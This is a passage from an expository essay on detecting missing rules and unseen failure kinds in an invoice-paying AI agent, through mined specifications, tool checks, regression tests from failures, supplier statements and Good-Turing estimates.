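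The method takes little work because nobody has to supply the right answer. It finds ambiguity well, but it can miss a plain omission. If every model would pay invoice 417 a second time, they all agree and the method reports nothing. The measurements of shared errors suggest that this may become more common as models improve. The researchers also built the requests from a set of values they chose, so a conflict involving any other value would not come up.

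### Rules from records and failures

A company that already runs an agent can look for missing rules in traces, the records of the agent's past runs. In specification mining, a program searches successful and failed traces for regularities and proposes them as rules. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, suggest collecting several kinds of rule, including conditions that must hold before an action, events that must come first and requirements that apply to the whole run, such as staying within a budget. Their essay is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

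If the company's records contain 50,000 payments for 50,000 different invoices, a miner will infer the rule "one payment per invoice". It may also infer "no payments on Sundays" and "no payment above 80,000 euros", because the records contain no such payments yet. The records support all three rules equally well. Only somebody who knows the business can tell that the first is a requirement and the second reflects the office calendar. Barke and Murali therefore treat mined rules as candidates for review, "not ground truth". Review can also fail, as the experiment with Daikon showed.

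Whether a run breaks a mined rule also depends on how the run is logged. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reserves a resource and then passes the work to a second agent. A rule forbids reserving the same resource twice without releasing it in between. The same run complies if the log records the first agent's release before the second agent starts, but breaks the rule if the log records it after the second agent has finished.

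Some omissions can be found before the agent runs. Barke and Murali propose checking the agent's instructions against its tools. In their example, an agent is instructed to issue refunds but has no tool that shows whether the customer has returned the goods. The invoice agent has the same problem if it is instructed to "pay each valid invoice" but has no tool that lists earlier payments. A reviewer can notice this in an afternoon, and the company would have to fix it anyway before a rule against double payment could work.

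Failures are the most direct evidence of a missing rule. When an agent skips a confirmation that everyone assumed it would request, Barke and Murali take this as a sign that its instructions, tools or memory settings left out a requirement. The developer can save the trace of the failure as a test and run it on every later version. The developer can also vary its details to create more tests, because the next failure will differ in some detail and a test that only repeats the incident protects against very little. After a double payment, for example, the company could try two invoices with the same content but different numbers, or one invoice that arrives by both post and email.

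### Accounts that do not use the rules

A supplier's accounts can reveal a double payment even if nobody at the company has thought to look for one. Many suppliers send a monthly statement of what they have billed and received. If invoice 417 was for 4,000 euros and the supplier has received 8,000, the statement shows a credit of 4,000 euros. The supplier's accounts don't depend on the company's three rules, its choice of features or its record of normal behaviour.

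The statement also catches errors that are too rare to show up in daily counts, such as one duplicate a month, because the credit appears at its full size on a single supplier's statement. The disadvantage is delay. A bug that causes six duplicates a day produces about 180 in a month. The company can usually recover the money afterwards, but a check on outcomes comes too late for a deleted archive or a leaked password.

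Complaints work in a similar way, and they led Anthropic to its infrastructure bugs. But a company that relies on complaints will learn about most missed payments and few double ones, because a supplier who has not been paid will call within weeks, while one paid twice may say nothing. If the supplier is the fraudster, its statement will match the fraud. Outcome checks are most useful when the person who notices the harm also has a reason to report it.

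### How many kinds of failure are still unseen?

After all these searches, the company will want to know how much it has missed. A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a partial answer. If a record contains *n* incidents, and *n*₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about

*n*₁ / *n*.

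Suppose the company has recorded 40 incidents, 12 of which are the only one of their kind. The estimate is 12/40, or 30%.

Of the 40 incidents in the record, 12 are each the only one of their kind. Each of those 12 would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 39. If the next incident comes from the same source as these, the chance that it will be of a kind not yet in the record is about 12 in 40, or 30%.

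With 40 incidents the estimate is rough. Its standard error is approximately

√(*n*₁(1 − *n*₁/*n*) + 2*n*₂) / *n*,

where *n*₂ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly twice. If there are five such kinds, the standard error is 0.107, so the 95% range runs from about 9% to 51%. Even the lower end would be useful to a manager who believes that the list of failures is complete.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind. Suppose "paid twice after a late confirmation" and "paid twice after a double scan" each happened once. If the accountant files them separately, they add two to *n*₁, but if she files them together as "paid twice", they add nothing because that kind has occurred twice. The company should settle its categories before it counts, and make them about as broad as the rules it would write in response.

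The estimate covers only incidents that somebody notices. If the company has never discovered a double payment, the 40 incidents include none, and the 30% does not include the chance of finding the first. Checking supplier statements would improve the estimate by adding such failures to the record. The estimate also doesn't predict how soon the next incident will come or how much damage it will do.

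A model update breaks the assumption behind the method, which is that the next incident comes from the same mix of failures as the recorded ones. A new version may stop misreading dates but start retrying payments that an older version would have abandoned. Suppose that, after an update, half of all incidents come from behaviour that the old version never showed, while the other half follow the old pattern. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then

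0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30% = 65%,

although the record still gives 30%. The company can't correct for this in advance, because it doesn't know what share of incidents will come from new behaviour. Comparing the two versions may show where the model has changed, but not how often the changes will cause harm. The company has to start a new count with each version, and a developer that replaces its model every two months may never collect 40 incidents from the same one.
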